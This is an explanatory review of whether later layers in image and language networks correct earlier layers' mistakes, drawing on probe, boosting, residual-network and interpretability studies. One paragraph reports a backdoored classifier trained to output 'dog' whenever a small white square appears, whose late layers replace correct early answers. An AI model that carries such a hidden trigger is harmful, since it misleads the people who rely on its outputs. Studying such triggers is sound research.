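w · x ≈ z_1 (w · d_1) + z_2 (w · d_2) + … + z_n (w · d_n)

leaving aside constant terms. Each feature's contribution is its activation times the match between its direction and the readout. The features with the largest average contributions to a class usually included objects and their parts, as one would expect. They also included features that are active everywhere in the image except on the object. For rabbits, foxes and cats, such an "Elsewhere" feature was among the top three.

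An "Elsewhere" feature for cats depends on the cat but is active only outside it. A map of its active patches makes it look like a background detector, but when the researchers masked the cat, the feature disappeared from the background too. An overlap score like the one in network dissection would therefore miss the feature's dependence on the cat.

Fel and colleagues found that the 50 features that matter most for segmentation (dividing an image into regions) all followed the outlines of objects. Their examples included animal ears, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins. Such a feature can be active on every ear in a set of cat photographs because it responds to the edge between an animal and its background. Someone who saw only those photographs would label it "ear". Photographs of ears against the animal's own fur would help show whether the feature responds to ears or to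 that edge.

The photographs used to choose a label can also make it too broad. Stevens and colleagues searched DINOv2 for a feature that responds to Brazil, as one in CLIP appeared to. They found one that was active on their Brazilian photographs, but on ImageNet it responded most strongly to lamps. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the images that activate a feature most strongly may not explain it when the feature isn't confined to one region, as with the "Elsewhere" features. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes finding the precise visual meaning of such features as challenging even with the newer methods.

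Fel and colleagues also doubt that a single direction is always the right description. They hypothesize that a patch's activations combine positions relative to several landmarks, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. "Ear" would then be a region near a landmark, and moving far enough along the ear direction would take the activations out of that region instead of representing an ear more strongly. This hypothesis fits several of their measurements, such as directions that bunch together more than the simpler account predicts.

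### Changing a feature and measuring the effect

Images that activate a feature can't show whether the network uses it, a point that *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes about vision models in particular. Stevens and colleagues tested for use by changing one weight, rebuilding the activations and passing them on. They also added the original error back. If the weight of feature j changes from z_j to z_j′, the offset, the error and all the other features cancel out, leaving

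x′ = x + (z_j′ − z_j) d_j

The intervention therefore changes the activations along only one direction. In the two-unit example, setting the ear weight to zero turns (5, 2) into (3, 0), which is exactly the activation pattern for long fur without an ear. Switching off unit A instead gives (0, 2), which removes the fur and leaves half of the ear's contribution. Dictionary features can thus allow selective removal where single units don't. However, adding the error back preserves any information about ears that it contains.

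In a photograph that CLIP had classified as a blue jay, Stevens and colleagues selected the wing and found that its most prominent feature responded to blue feathers. When they suppressed this feature, the prediction shifted to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. This specific change suggests that "blue feathers" is roughly the right description of the feature. In DINOv2, suppressing a feature for sand changed the labels of sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water" and had little effect on the rest of the image. Both are single examples, and neither feature represents an object part, since the first responds to the colour of the feathers rather than to the wing, and the second responds to sand.

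Pach and colleagues measured the effect on a larger scale in LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images. They gave it a blank white image, asked what the image showed, and raised each of 1,000 features to a high value, one at a time. They measured how well the one-word answer matched the images that normally activate the feature. The average similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, images paired with the right class name averaged 0.283, and randomly paired ones averaged 0.185.

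Raising a feature to a high value in every patch shows that the chatbot can respond to that direction, but ordinary photographs may never produce such activations. Suppressing a feature comes closer to testing what the model normally uses. When Pach and colleagues suppressed features for knives and laptops, LLaVA first mistook the knives for wooden utensils and the laptop for a computer monitor, then left them out of its descriptions while still naming the other things in the picture. However, these are only two examples, and both involve whole objects rather than parts.

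In the corresponding experiment for ears, researchers would suppress an ear feature in many cat photographs and count how often the network's answer changes. Frequent changes would be good evidence that the network uses the feature, provided that suppressing other features of similar strength changed the answer less often. A null result would be harder to interpret, as it is for single units, because the dictionary may have split ears into a dozen features by breed, angle and fur length.

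## How a later layer could correct an earlier one

A network could detect ears accurately but never use that information to correct a wrong answer. A simple numerical example shows how it could. A classifier tells cats from dogs using two numbers: s is 1 for short hair and 0 for long hair, and e is 1 for pointed ears and 0 for any others. A positive score means "cat".

An early block (a few layers with a residual connection around them) computes 2s − 1. This is right for the typical short-haired cat but wrong for long-haired cats and short-haired dogs. A later block then adds 4e − 2.

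| Animal | s | e | Early score | Later block adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haired cat | 1 | 1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Long-haired cat | 0 | 1 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Short-haired dog, floppy ears | 1 | 0 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Long-haired dog, floppy ears | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Short-haired cat, folded ears | 1 | 0 | +1 | −2 | −1 |

The later block reverses both early mistakes, so this is revision in the strict sense. But it also misclassifies the cat with folded ears, which the early score got right. This cat and the short-haired dog have the same values of s and e, so no function of s and e can classify both correctly. Telling them apart would take a third feature, such as the shape of the muzzle.

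The later block adds 2 for pointed ears and subtracts 2 otherwise, whether the early score was right or wrong. This always outweighs the hair's contribution, so the total is positive exactly when e is 1, and the final answer depends only on the ears.

### The same classifier with nothing to correct

The total is 2s + 4e − 3, which a single unit can compute without an intermediate answer. A network could also apply the two blocks in the opposite order. The ear block would then classify the first four animals correctly, and the hair block wouldn't change any answers. All three networks give the same output for every animal, but only the original one corrects errors. Whether a network corrects itself therefore depends on how it splits the function between layers, which can't be determined from its final output.

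The best-known theorems about depth also don't show that later layers correct earlier ones. In *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017) consider functions that combine their inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. To guarantee an error of at most ε on general smooth functions of n inputs, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) units, where m measures smoothness. For functions with the paired structure, a deep network with matching connections needs on the order of (n − 1)ε^(−2/m). With eight inputs, m = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 units against 70, ignoring constants. The theorem assumes that the function has this structure, and it shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The deep network needs fewer units because it combines partial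 results, none of which has to be a wrong answer.

The toy classifier also shows why training may never produce the correction. Convert the score to a probability of "cat" with p = 1/(1 + exp(−score)), and suppose that the training set contains only short-haired cats with pointed ears and long-haired dogs with floppy ears. The early score classifies all of them correctly, with a loss of 0.31 per photograph. Adding the ear block lowers the loss to 0.05, but so does tripling the hair score to 6s − 3, which gives these animals the same totals. The data therefore don't favor ears over hair, and with the tripled score a long-haired cat gets −3, which is further from the right answer than before.

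Correcting errors on a few exceptions in the training set lowers the average loss only slightly. Raising the score for a long-haired cat from −1 to +1 lowers the loss on that photograph by 1, so if one photograph in 1,000 shows such a cat, the average loss falls by 0.001.

### Moving against the gradient

Real blocks change hundreds or thousands of activations instead of a single score, but the same reasoning applies to them. Let h be the activations that enter a block, F(h) the increment that the block adds, and L(h) the loss that would result from applying the network's final classifier to h directly. If the increment is small, then

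L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∇L(h)

The gradient ∇L(h) gives how fast the loss rises with each activation. The block lowers the loss when the dot product of its output and this gradient is negative, meaning the output points at least partly against the gradient.

For the long-haired cat, h is just the score, −1. The loss is 1.313 and its slope is −0.731. If a block adds 0.1, the formula predicts a loss of 1.240, and the true value is 1.241. If the block adds 2, as in the toy classifier, the formula predicts −0.149, which is impossible because this loss is never negative. The true value is 0.313. The formula is therefore a good approximation only when the adjustment is small.

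In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) applied this expansion to each block in turn. To first order, the final loss is the loss at some earlier block plus the sum of the dot products for all the blocks after it. Training favours a low sum, so it favours blocks that point against the gradient, although one block may raise the loss if others lower it by more. The block must also be able to produce a useful direction. According to *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026), at least one of the directions available to the block must not be perpendicular to the gradient.

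A later block can lower the loss without correcting an error. For the ordinary short-haired cat, it lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.05 by increasing confidence in an answer that was already right. When a trained network classifies a new photograph, a block also can't calculate which change would lower the loss, because the gradient depends on the label, which the network doesn't have. At best, the block has learned which changes usually lowered the loss for similar activations in training.

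Jastrzębski and colleagues tested their account on four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the cosine of the angle between the vector each block adds and the gradient, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average cosine was negative for every block and more negative for later blocks, but in the last block of a 110-layer network it was only about −0.1. The vector that block adds has 4,096 dimensions, and the cosine between random directions in that space is typically about 0.016 in size. The −0.1 is therefore unlikely to be chance, but most of what the block adds is still perpendicular to the gradient.

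In two of the networks, the first few blocks made large changes to the activations, up to twice their original size, and removing them made performance collapse. Most later blocks made small changes, and removing one did little harm. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks mainly build new representations and later ones mainly refine them.

Small refinements can reverse only narrow mistakes, so they wouldn't help if the early layers had confidently classified a Persian cat as a dog. Jastrzębski and colleagues studied borderline photographs, for which a change of less than 10 per cent in probability would switch the answer between right and wrong. Over the last five blocks of the 110-layer network, the next block often corrected many of these, but increased the loss on photographs that the network already had right. When they applied the last block 20 more times, with its output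 scaled down, accuracy on borderline test photographs rose from 43 to 53 per cent. Only about 51 of the 10,000 test photographs were borderline, so the gain was about five photographs.

### Refining the same features

*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) gives an earlier account of residual networks, based on features instead of the loss. It starts from the finding that removing almost any layer from a residual network did little harm, as did many changes to the order of its layers. If every layer built a new level of representation from the one below, removing a layer should ruin everything after it. This happened in a 15-layer VGG network, whose error on CIFAR-10 rose to about 90 per cent, the level of guessing.

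Greff and colleagues proposed that the blocks within a stage (a run of blocks whose activations have the same dimensions) all estimate the same features. The first block gives a rough estimate and the others improve it. If a_k is the estimate of a feature after block k, and A is the value on which the estimates converge, they require that

E[a_k − A] = 0

where E is the average over all inputs. Subtracting this equation for one block from the equation for the next gives E[a_k − a_(k−1)] = 0. Each block's increment must therefore average zero, although it can be large for any one photograph.

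They checked this on a 50-layer residual network with 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In the first three of the network's four stages, the estimates' average difference from A was close to zero, and the spread of the differences shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the estimates were too low on average.

This result doesn't show that the feature becomes more accurate, because A is the value the feature approaches, not its correct value. If A is simply the value at the end of the stage, even random changes would pass the test. Suppose four blocks each add independent noise with an average of zero and a variance of 1. The variance of the difference from the final value then falls from 3 after the first block to 2, 1 and 0 after the next three, even though the noise hasn't improved the feature.

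Greff and colleagues also reproduce pictures from another study that come closer to showing a correction. The pictures show one filter's nine strongest responses in each of three blocks of a 50-layer network. In the first block, three were to light sources and six to reflected highlights. In the later blocks, eight were to highlights, apparently because the filter was using more of the surrounding image. If the filter is a highlight detector, the later blocks removed two of its three false alarms. But the nine strongest responses are little guide to the rest, as the tests of other networks showed.

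A residual block can remove an earlier value only by adding its negative. Highway networks, a related design, can also replace the value, because they compute a weighted average of the old value and a new one. Greff and colleagues showed that this is the best way to combine two estimates that are both right on average. If the estimates have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate then has a variance of 0.8, lower than either original. In a small language model, the highway design had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 79.1, compared with 91.3 for the residual design. The researchers suggest that this task requires changing some features drastically while keeping others.

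### Training new units on the remaining error

Ordinary training only permits later layers to correct earlier ones, but some procedures require it. In *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, Fahlman and Lebiere (1990) introduced a network that starts with no hidden units and adds them one at a time. The procedure first trains direct connections from the inputs to the outputs. When the error stops falling, it trains a candidate unit, not yet connected to the output, to maximise

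S = | Σ (V − V̄)(E − Ē) |

The sum runs over the training examples. V is the candidate's activation, E is the remaining error (the output minus the target), and the bars mark averages. With several outputs, the procedure adds up S over all of them. It then connects the candidate, freezes its input weights, retrains all the output weights and repeats the process. Each new unit receives the original inputs and the activations of all earlier units.

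For example, suppose 100 photographs show 45 short-haired cats, 5 long-haired cats, 5 short-haired dogs and 45 long-haired dogs, with a target of +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The best linear fit from hair length alone outputs 0.8 for short hair and −0.8 for long hair. The error is −1.8 for each long-haired cat and +1.8 for each short-haired dog. If all the cats and none of the dogs have pointed ears, a candidate that detects pointed ears gets S = 18. A second hair detector gets S = 0, because the existing output already uses all the information that hair length provides. When the procedure retrains the output weights, it gives all the weight to ears and none to hair.

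Fahlman and Lebiere's evidence was experimental. In their main test, the network had to separate 194 points on two interlocking spirals. The procedure succeeded in all 100 runs, with 12 to 19 hidden units and an average of 1,700 passes through the data, compared with 20,000 for the best result with standard backpropagation. They thought backpropagation was slow because all its units change at once, so each has to adapt to a moving target. Freezing the units removes that problem, but it also means that a poor early detector stays poor and later units have to compensate for it.

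Boosting works on a similar principle. It trains a series of weak classifiers, each with more weight on the examples that the previous ones got wrong, and adds up their scores. Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, adapted it to residual networks. They attach a temporary linear classifier to the activations after each block. Let o_t be its score before block t and α_t a scaling factor. The contribution of block t is

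h_t = α_(t+1) o_(t+1) − α_t o_t

Adding these up cancels every score except the last. The network's output is therefore a scaled sum of contributions, as in boosting. This algebra holds for any sequence of scores, so it doesn't show that any block corrects another.

The correction comes from the training procedure, which trains one block at a time. After each block, it multiplies each example's weight by exp(−y h_t), where y is +1 or −1 according to the label, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the first contribution is 2s − 1, the ten exceptions among the 100 photographs go from 10 per cent of the total weight to 45 per cent. Training therefore strongly favours using ears in the next block.

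Huang and colleagues proved that the training error after T blocks is at most exp(−Tγ²/2), assuming that every block improves on the previous one by at least a certain relative amount, measured by γ, and that successive scores meet a condition on how they vary together. With γ = 0.1, the bound is 88 per cent after 25 blocks, which is too high to be useful, and 0.7 per cent after 1,000. They found that γ stayed above zero in a 50-block network trained by their procedure.

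Ordinary end-to-end training doesn't enforce that condition. Intermediate activations have to be useful to the next block, but they don't have to support a good classifier of their own. *Random Feature Representation Boosting* (2025) makes a similar distinction between building up one representation for a single strong predictor and combining many weak predictors.

On CIFAR-10, the block-by-block procedure reached 82.1 per cent accuracy on test photographs, compared with 80 per cent for end-to-end training with the same number of weight updates. End-to-end training with about 30 times as many updates reached 90.0 per cent. Starting from the block-by-block result and continuing end to end gave 88.1 per cent. In this experiment, correcting one block's errors with the next was a workable way to train a network quickly, but longer end-to-end training produced a more accurate one.

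### When the remaining error is noise

A procedure that concentrates on the remaining errors also concentrates on wrong labels. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 training photographs have the wrong label, and that an early classifier identifies those 10 and 960 of the others correctly. It then disagrees with the labels 40 times, and in 10 of those cases the label is wrong. If the next block fixes 25 of the 30 genuine mistakes, 15 disagreements remain, 10 of them due to wrong labels. A further block can lower the training loss most easily by memorising those 10 wrong labels, which may make the network less accurate on new photographs.

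The theorem of Huang and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it concerns training error. Their separate bound for new data includes a term that grows at least in proportion to depth. Their block-by-block network correctly classified 92.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training photographs, ten points more than for the test photographs. They attribute the overfitting to the choice of architecture, and the gap was almost as large after long end-to-end training, so the experiment doesn't show that fitting remaining errors caused the overfitting.

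Jastrzębski and colleagues saw a related effect in an ordinarily trained network. The training loss kept falling through the last block, but the test loss rose after it. Applying the last block repeatedly also raised the test loss, even though accuracy improved slightly. Loss and accuracy can rise together because a block can correct a few narrowly wrong answers while making other wrong answers more confident. If the probability of the right class for a wrong answer falls from 0.1 to 0.01, accuracy doesn't change, but the loss on that example doubles from 2.3 to 4.6.

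### Repairing the early layer instead

End-to-end training can also change the early layer so that it no longer makes the mistake. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that this is central to how deep networks learn. In one of their examples, the function to learn is

x_1⁴ + 2x_2⁴ + 0.1(x_1⁴ + 2x_2⁴ + x_3²)²

The first part is simple, and the second is a small but more complicated function of the first. Ideally, a lower layer would learn x_1⁴ + 2x_2⁴ and a higher layer would build the rest from it. If the lower layer trains alone, however, it is fitted to the whole function and may learn (x_1² + √0.1 x_3²)² + 2x_2⁴ instead. The extra x_3 is a kind of overfitting, because the lower layer is approximating something too complicated for it. When both layers train together, the higher layer gradually accounts for the complicated part. The lower layer then has only the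 simple part left to fit, and x_3 disappears from its features.

This is the nearest theoretical counterpart to the cat story, but the correction runs backward, from the higher layer to the earlier one. The higher layer's presence during training lets gradient descent repair a faulty feature in the earlier layer, rather than leaving the higher layer to compensate for it in the finished network. After such training, the network may show no trace of the original mistake.

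Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a variant of gradient descent can learn a whole class of such functions efficiently. The proof assumes that units square their inputs, that connections skip over layers, that the inputs follow certain distributions, and that each further level of the function contributes much less than the one before. The number of layers must also grow more slowly than log log d, where d is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, log log d is only about 4 (with logarithms to base 2), so the result doesn't cover an ordinary 50-layer image classifier. They did see something similar in AlexNet. After they had trained the first layer alone until it stopped improving, training all the layers together improved its features further.

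Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, proved that residual networks can learn a hierarchy one layer at a time, without this backward correction. His theorem assumes that every training example comes with all its labels, including simple ones from which the network can compute the harder ones. A photograph of a car might have labels for wheels and windows as well as "car". With such labels, an early layer has its own targets, so its output for wheels can be wrong. Daniely acknowledges that a training example usually has only one of its labels. For a classifier trained only on "cat" and "dog", his theorem doesn't show that a layer for ears will form.

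### Averaging instead of correcting

Several layers can also reduce error together without any of them correcting another. Suppose that each of n layers contributes an estimate that is right on average but has its own random error. If the errors are independent and equally large, averaging the estimates reduces the mean squared error to 1/n of a single estimate's. This doesn't require any layer to have information about the others' errors.

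Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues argue in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) that most layers of large language models work this way. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, they measured how far each layer turned the activations. The first and last layers turned them by almost a right angle, while most middle layers made similar small turns for 99.6 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words). In deeper models in the same family, each middle layer turned them less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. This would be unexpected if the extra layers built new, more abstract features. The changes made by neighbouring layers were also only weakly correlated, which is evidence against a smooth path of refinement.

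They then fitted a formula to about 200 published results for language models of different sizes. The depth-dependent part of the loss fell as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3, which is compatible with the 1/n of averaging. To find out what could cause this, they trained small residual networks with 6 to 48 blocks to imitate one with 128. When the 128 blocks had unrelated weights, the loss again fell roughly as 1/n. When the blocks all had the same weights, which makes the path smooth, the loss fell roughly as 1/n early in training, but much faster with depth after enough training.

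The evidence is indirect, since angles don't show what a layer computes. The models also process text, not photographs, and Liu and colleagues say that no single account fits every layer. But their result weakens the case for correction in residual networks, because much of the earlier evidence fits averaging just as well. If a layer adds an independent estimate that is right on average, its contribution will also tend to point against the gradient, and removing the layer will do little harm. A later layer is correcting an earlier one only if its contribution changes when the earlier one goes wrong.

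## Reading off an answer at each layer

To find out what answer is available before the last layer, a researcher has to attach a readout. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, describe the standard method. If h is the list of activations at some layer, the probe computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W and b to lower the usual classification loss on labelled photographs and leaves the network's own weights alone. Each layer gets its own probe. The training problem has no local minima in which a probe could get stuck, so a difference between two fully trained probes comes from the activations and the training photographs, not from a lucky starting point.

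Later layers receive the activations h, not the probe's output, so a probe's answer is not the network's answer. If the probe at layer 5 outputs "dog" for a Persian cat, the network may have nothing at that layer that corresponds to "dog".

### Accuracy rises with depth

Alain and Bengio put probes after each of the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The probes misclassified 94 per cent of new photographs after the first block, 76 per cent after the seventh, 51 per cent after the thirteenth and 31 per cent after the last. The error rate rose only once from one block to the next, by one percentage point.

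Some of this improvement could be because the later probes are larger. To keep the probes manageable, Alain and Bengio pooled each filter's map into one number, which left 256 numbers per photograph in the first blocks and 2,048 in the last. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the error fell from 77 to 51 per cent across blocks 8 to 13, which all have 1,024 filters.

The classes became easier to separate at almost every block, although training applies the loss only at the output. However, the probes' accuracy can also rise with depth in an untrained network. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across layers whose weights were still random, mostly at the first rectified linear step.

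### Fixes and breaks

An error rate also doesn't show which photographs changed. A fix is a change from a wrong readout at one layer to a right one at the next, and a break is the reverse. The table gives invented counts for two networks that each classify 100 photographs.

| | Right at both layers | Fixes | Breaks | Wrong at both layers | Right at layer 5 | Right at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
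| Network A | 60 | 5 | 0 | 35 | 60 | 65 |
| Network B | 40 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 60 | 65 |

The change in accuracy equals fixes minus breaks, so accuracy rises by five points in both networks. In network A, layer 6 fixes five wrong answers and breaks none. In network B, it changes 45 answers, almost half of them for the worse. Fixes minus breaks, summed over all layers, equals the last readout's accuracy minus the first one's. This total is therefore positive whenever the last readout is more accurate than the first, so the number of breaks is more informative.

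Some fixes and breaks come from the readouts alone. Suppose 20 photographs lie so close to the boundary that each readout has an even chance of getting each one right, independently of the other readout. The two readouts will produce about five fixes and five breaks, even if the layer between them does nothing. A researcher can estimate this effect by training two readouts on the same layer, each using a different half of the training photographs, and counting how often they disagree.

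### Right answers lost on the way

In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) attached six readouts to each of four convolutional networks, after roughly 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 per cent of the network's computation. Each readout shrinks the activation maps to at most 4 by 4 positions, then applies one linear layer. In some experiments they trained the readouts and the network together, which changes the network. In their main case study, they instead froze the weights of a trained VGG-16 and trained only the readouts.

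On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the first readout was right for 24 per cent of the test photographs and the network's final answer was right for 59 per cent. Kaya and colleagues' rounded figures imply the following breakdown.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First readout right | 21% | 3% |
| First readout wrong | 38% | 38% |

Between the first readout and the output, fixes outnumbered breaks by about twelve to one. This is good evidence that later layers make the right answer available to a linear readout for many photographs where it wasn't before, but weaker evidence that they reverse mistakes. The readout must output one of the 200 classes even when the activations hardly favour any of them, so some of the 38 per cent were probably guesses.

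Comparing two points misses answers that became right in the middle and wrong again later. Out of every 100 photographs, the final answer was wrong for 41, and for 16 of those at least one of the six readouts had been right. Across all the networks and tasks, such cases made up as much as about half of a network's errors. The share was highest on CIFAR-10, the easiest task, where the networks misclassified only 6 to 9 per cent of photographs and lost a right answer for 4 per cent of all photographs.

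Accuracy can conceal such changes, as it does in the last tenth of VGG-16's computation. The sixth readout was right for 59.3 per cent of photographs and the final classifier for 58.6 per cent. But for about 4 per cent of photographs, the final answer was right and every earlier readout was wrong. These are all fixes, and since accuracy still fell slightly, breaks in the same stretch must have affected nearly 5 per cent.

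The figure of one half comes from a lenient count, because a photograph is included if any of six readouts was right, even by a narrow margin. In these cases the readouts gave the right class an average probability of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for their other right answers. Kaya and colleagues also tried accepting the first answer whose probability exceeded a threshold. A perfect rule for when to stop would have raised the frozen VGG-16's accuracy to 75 per cent, but the best threshold raised it only to 60.4 per cent, because the probabilities rarely distinguished these right answers from wrong ones.

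Kaya and colleagues found 46 photographs that only the first readout classified correctly, and suspect that later layers pick up misleading details. For one photograph of a banana, heat maps of the influential regions suggest that the first readout relied on the banana's overall shape, while the final answer, "ice cream", was based on its exposed tip. Saliency maps like these are only suggestive evidence.

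Firmer evidence comes from a network deliberately trained to output "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of the picture. On these pictures, the fourth readout was still right 87 per cent of the time, the fifth 76 per cent, the sixth 38 per cent and the final classifier 12 per cent. The last layers had learned to replace a correct answer that was already available, so a late change of answer is not by itself evidence of improvement.

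The same study includes a few photographs of Persian cats, sorted by the first readout to classify them correctly. Typical portraits come first, and cats that are partly hidden or far from the camera come later. The sorting guarantees that earlier readouts misclassified the later images, so the only finding is that the cats in them look less typical. This fits the idea that later layers correct the errors of a narrow early detector, but it is a judgement by eye on a handful of pictures. "Persian cat" is also its own class in Tiny ImageNet, so the pictures don't compare long-haired cats with short-haired ones.

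### When the answer settles

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), used a readout that has no trained weights. For a new image, it finds the 30 training images with the most similar activations at a given layer and outputs their most common class. They define an image's prediction depth as the earliest layer from which this readout agrees with the network's final answer at every later layer. If the readouts at six successive layers output cat, dog, dog, cat, cat and cat, and the final answer is "cat", the prediction depth is the fourth layer. The definition doesn't use the true label, so an image that every readout misclassifies in the same way as the network has the lowest possible depth.

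Baldock and colleagues measured prediction depth in three kinds of network on four sets of small images. Answers that settled in earlier layers were more often right, and they varied less when the researchers retrained the network with a different random start and different training images. Networks also tended to learn the images with early-settling answers sooner. In VGG-16, the correlation between prediction depth and learning time ranged from 0.70 to 0.83.

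This comparison is between different images, and those whose answers settle late are harder, so it does not show that late layers make answers worse. For a single hard image, the late answer may still be better than the early one. Testing this requires following the same images through the layers, which Baldock and colleagues did for several kinds of difficult image in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

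They sorted images by comparing prediction depth when an image was in the training set with its depth when it was not. Their pictures of birds illustrate the results:

| Typical pictures | What the readouts output |
|---|---|
| Small garden birds | The right class throughout, with growing confidence |
| Birds in flight against a blue sky | The same wrong class throughout, such as "aeroplane" |
| Ostriches | The right class at first with moderate confidence, then a wrong one |
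| Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird | Little confidence in any class at first, then often the right one |

The last row is the closest to the cat example, since it includes uncommon subgroups that the network recognises only in its later layers. But the early layers gave no clear answer for these birds, whereas in the cat example they give a confident wrong one. When the early answer was clear and wrong, as for birds against the sky, the later layers mostly didn't change it. The answers for the rare birds also depended heavily on the random start, so the same network trained from a different start might not recognise them at all.

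For the 100 images most like the ostriches, the readout at layer 4 was right 98 per cent of the time and the full network 25 per cent. The way the images were selected favours this gap. An image enters the group if the early readouts link it to its true class when it is in the training set and disagree with the final answer when it isn't. These conditions pick out images with a right early answer and a wrong final one. The result shows that such images exist, but not how common they are.

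Baldock and colleagues also trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 after giving 40 per cent of the training images random labels. Readouts at earlier layers tended to assign a mislabelled image to its original class, while those at later layers tended to assign it to the memorised false label. The later layers therefore reduced the training loss but introduced errors about what the images show. Boosting also carries this risk of fitting the remaining errors, but here it appears in a network trained in the ordinary way.

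### Image patches that correct one another

Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, used readouts that identify what each patch of an image shows, because a readout that gives one answer per photograph can't show where in the picture a change came from. They studied chatbots that accept pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into patches (576 with CLIP), a two-layer adapter converts the patches' activations into a form that a language model can process, and the language model processes them along with the user's text. Each position in the language model can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and the picture comes before the text, so the user's question can't influence the patches.

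Wu and colleagues trained a linear probe at each stage to assign each patch to one of 150 classes, such as wall, sky or ceiling. They scored the results by intersection over union, averaged over the classes. SigLIP, in the table, is an encoder trained on images paired with text, like CLIP.

| Image encoder | Encoder output | After the adapter | Best language-model layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.4 | 33.2 | 40.7 |
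| SigLIP | 38.7 | 31.4 | 35.4 |
| DINOv2 | 45.6 | 42.9 | 44.5 |

With all three encoders, the score fell at the adapter and rose again in the language model. With CLIP, it ended up higher than it had been at the encoder. With SigLIP and DINOv2, it regained about half of what it had lost at the adapter.

To find the cause of the recovery, Wu and colleagues intervened on the attention between patches. For each patch, attention gives every other patch a score and converts the scores into weights with a softmax, so setting a score to minus infinity reduces that patch's weight to zero. They used photographs in which the probes misclassified some ceiling patches as sky. When they blocked all attention to the patches classified as sky, the misclassified patches changed to the correct class in earlier layers than usual. When they instead blocked attention to the patches correctly classified as ceiling,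 more of the errors persisted into the middle and late layers.

They then repeated the test on many images, using patches misread as sky, ceiling or grass. If 40 patches are wrongly labelled "sky" at the start and 10 are still labelled "sky" at layer 20, the remaining share is 25 per cent. Blocking the wrong class made this share fall faster for all three classes, and blocking the right class kept it higher, at times above its starting value.

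This is revision in the strict sense, and it depends on identifiable information from elsewhere in the picture. A comparison of separately trained models also supports this. The first patch, in the top left corner, normally can't attend to any other part of the picture. The probe's accuracy on that patch was 62.0 per cent in the normal model and 76.3 per cent in a model trained with attention in both directions. The advantage shrank over the patches that followed.

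The aggregate measure counts a patch that changes from "sky" to "wall" as repaired even if it shows a ceiling. The two kinds of blocking may also remove different amounts of the picture. If 200 patches are correctly read as ceiling and 20 are misread as sky, blocking the first group removes ten times as much as blocking the second. Blocking 200 wall patches instead would show how much of the harm comes from the amount removed. Because the intervention applies to all layers at once, it can't identify which layers make the repair.

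The repair also doesn't require a mechanism that responds specifically to errors. For example, a positive score might mean "ceiling", and one ceiling patch might score −1 while its three neighbours score +2 each. Averaging the four scores gives +1.25, which corrects the patch. The same averaging would erase a small lamp that the early layers had recognised correctly. Attention is more selective than a plain average, but it has a similar limit. Wu and colleagues note that the process can't restore fine detail that the encoder missed, or repair an error when the picture has no correctly classified patches to use.

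### Changing guesses in language models

Researchers have studied intermediate answers most closely in language models, which predict the next token of a text. The usual readout is the logit lens, which applies the model's final classifier to an earlier layer. It needs no training, but it can fail if the earlier layer encodes the same information along different directions than the final layer does. The tuned lens passes the activations through a linear map before applying the classifier. The map is trained to make the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible, even when the model's prediction is wrong.

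In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues applied the tuned lens to four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction at the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens (words such as "the") more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the output. By the last layer, the model had replaced almost 80 per cent of these early predictions. They call this pattern "guess, then refine".

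The 80 per cent are flips, meaning changes from an intermediate guess to a different final output, whether or not the change corrects an error. If the lens gives "Canberra" at layer 20 and the model outputs "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, it counts the same as a change from "Sydney" to "Canberra".

It is also doubtful whether the early guesses are mistakes. Without information about the context, the best guess is a common word, so the lens may output "the" when a layer contains little information about the context. To check whether the lens itself caused this preference, Gupta and colleagues retrained it with a thousand times fewer updates for the most common token, and that token still dominated the early layers. This makes a fault in the lens less likely, but the early guesses could still reflect a lack of information rather than an error that later layers must correct.

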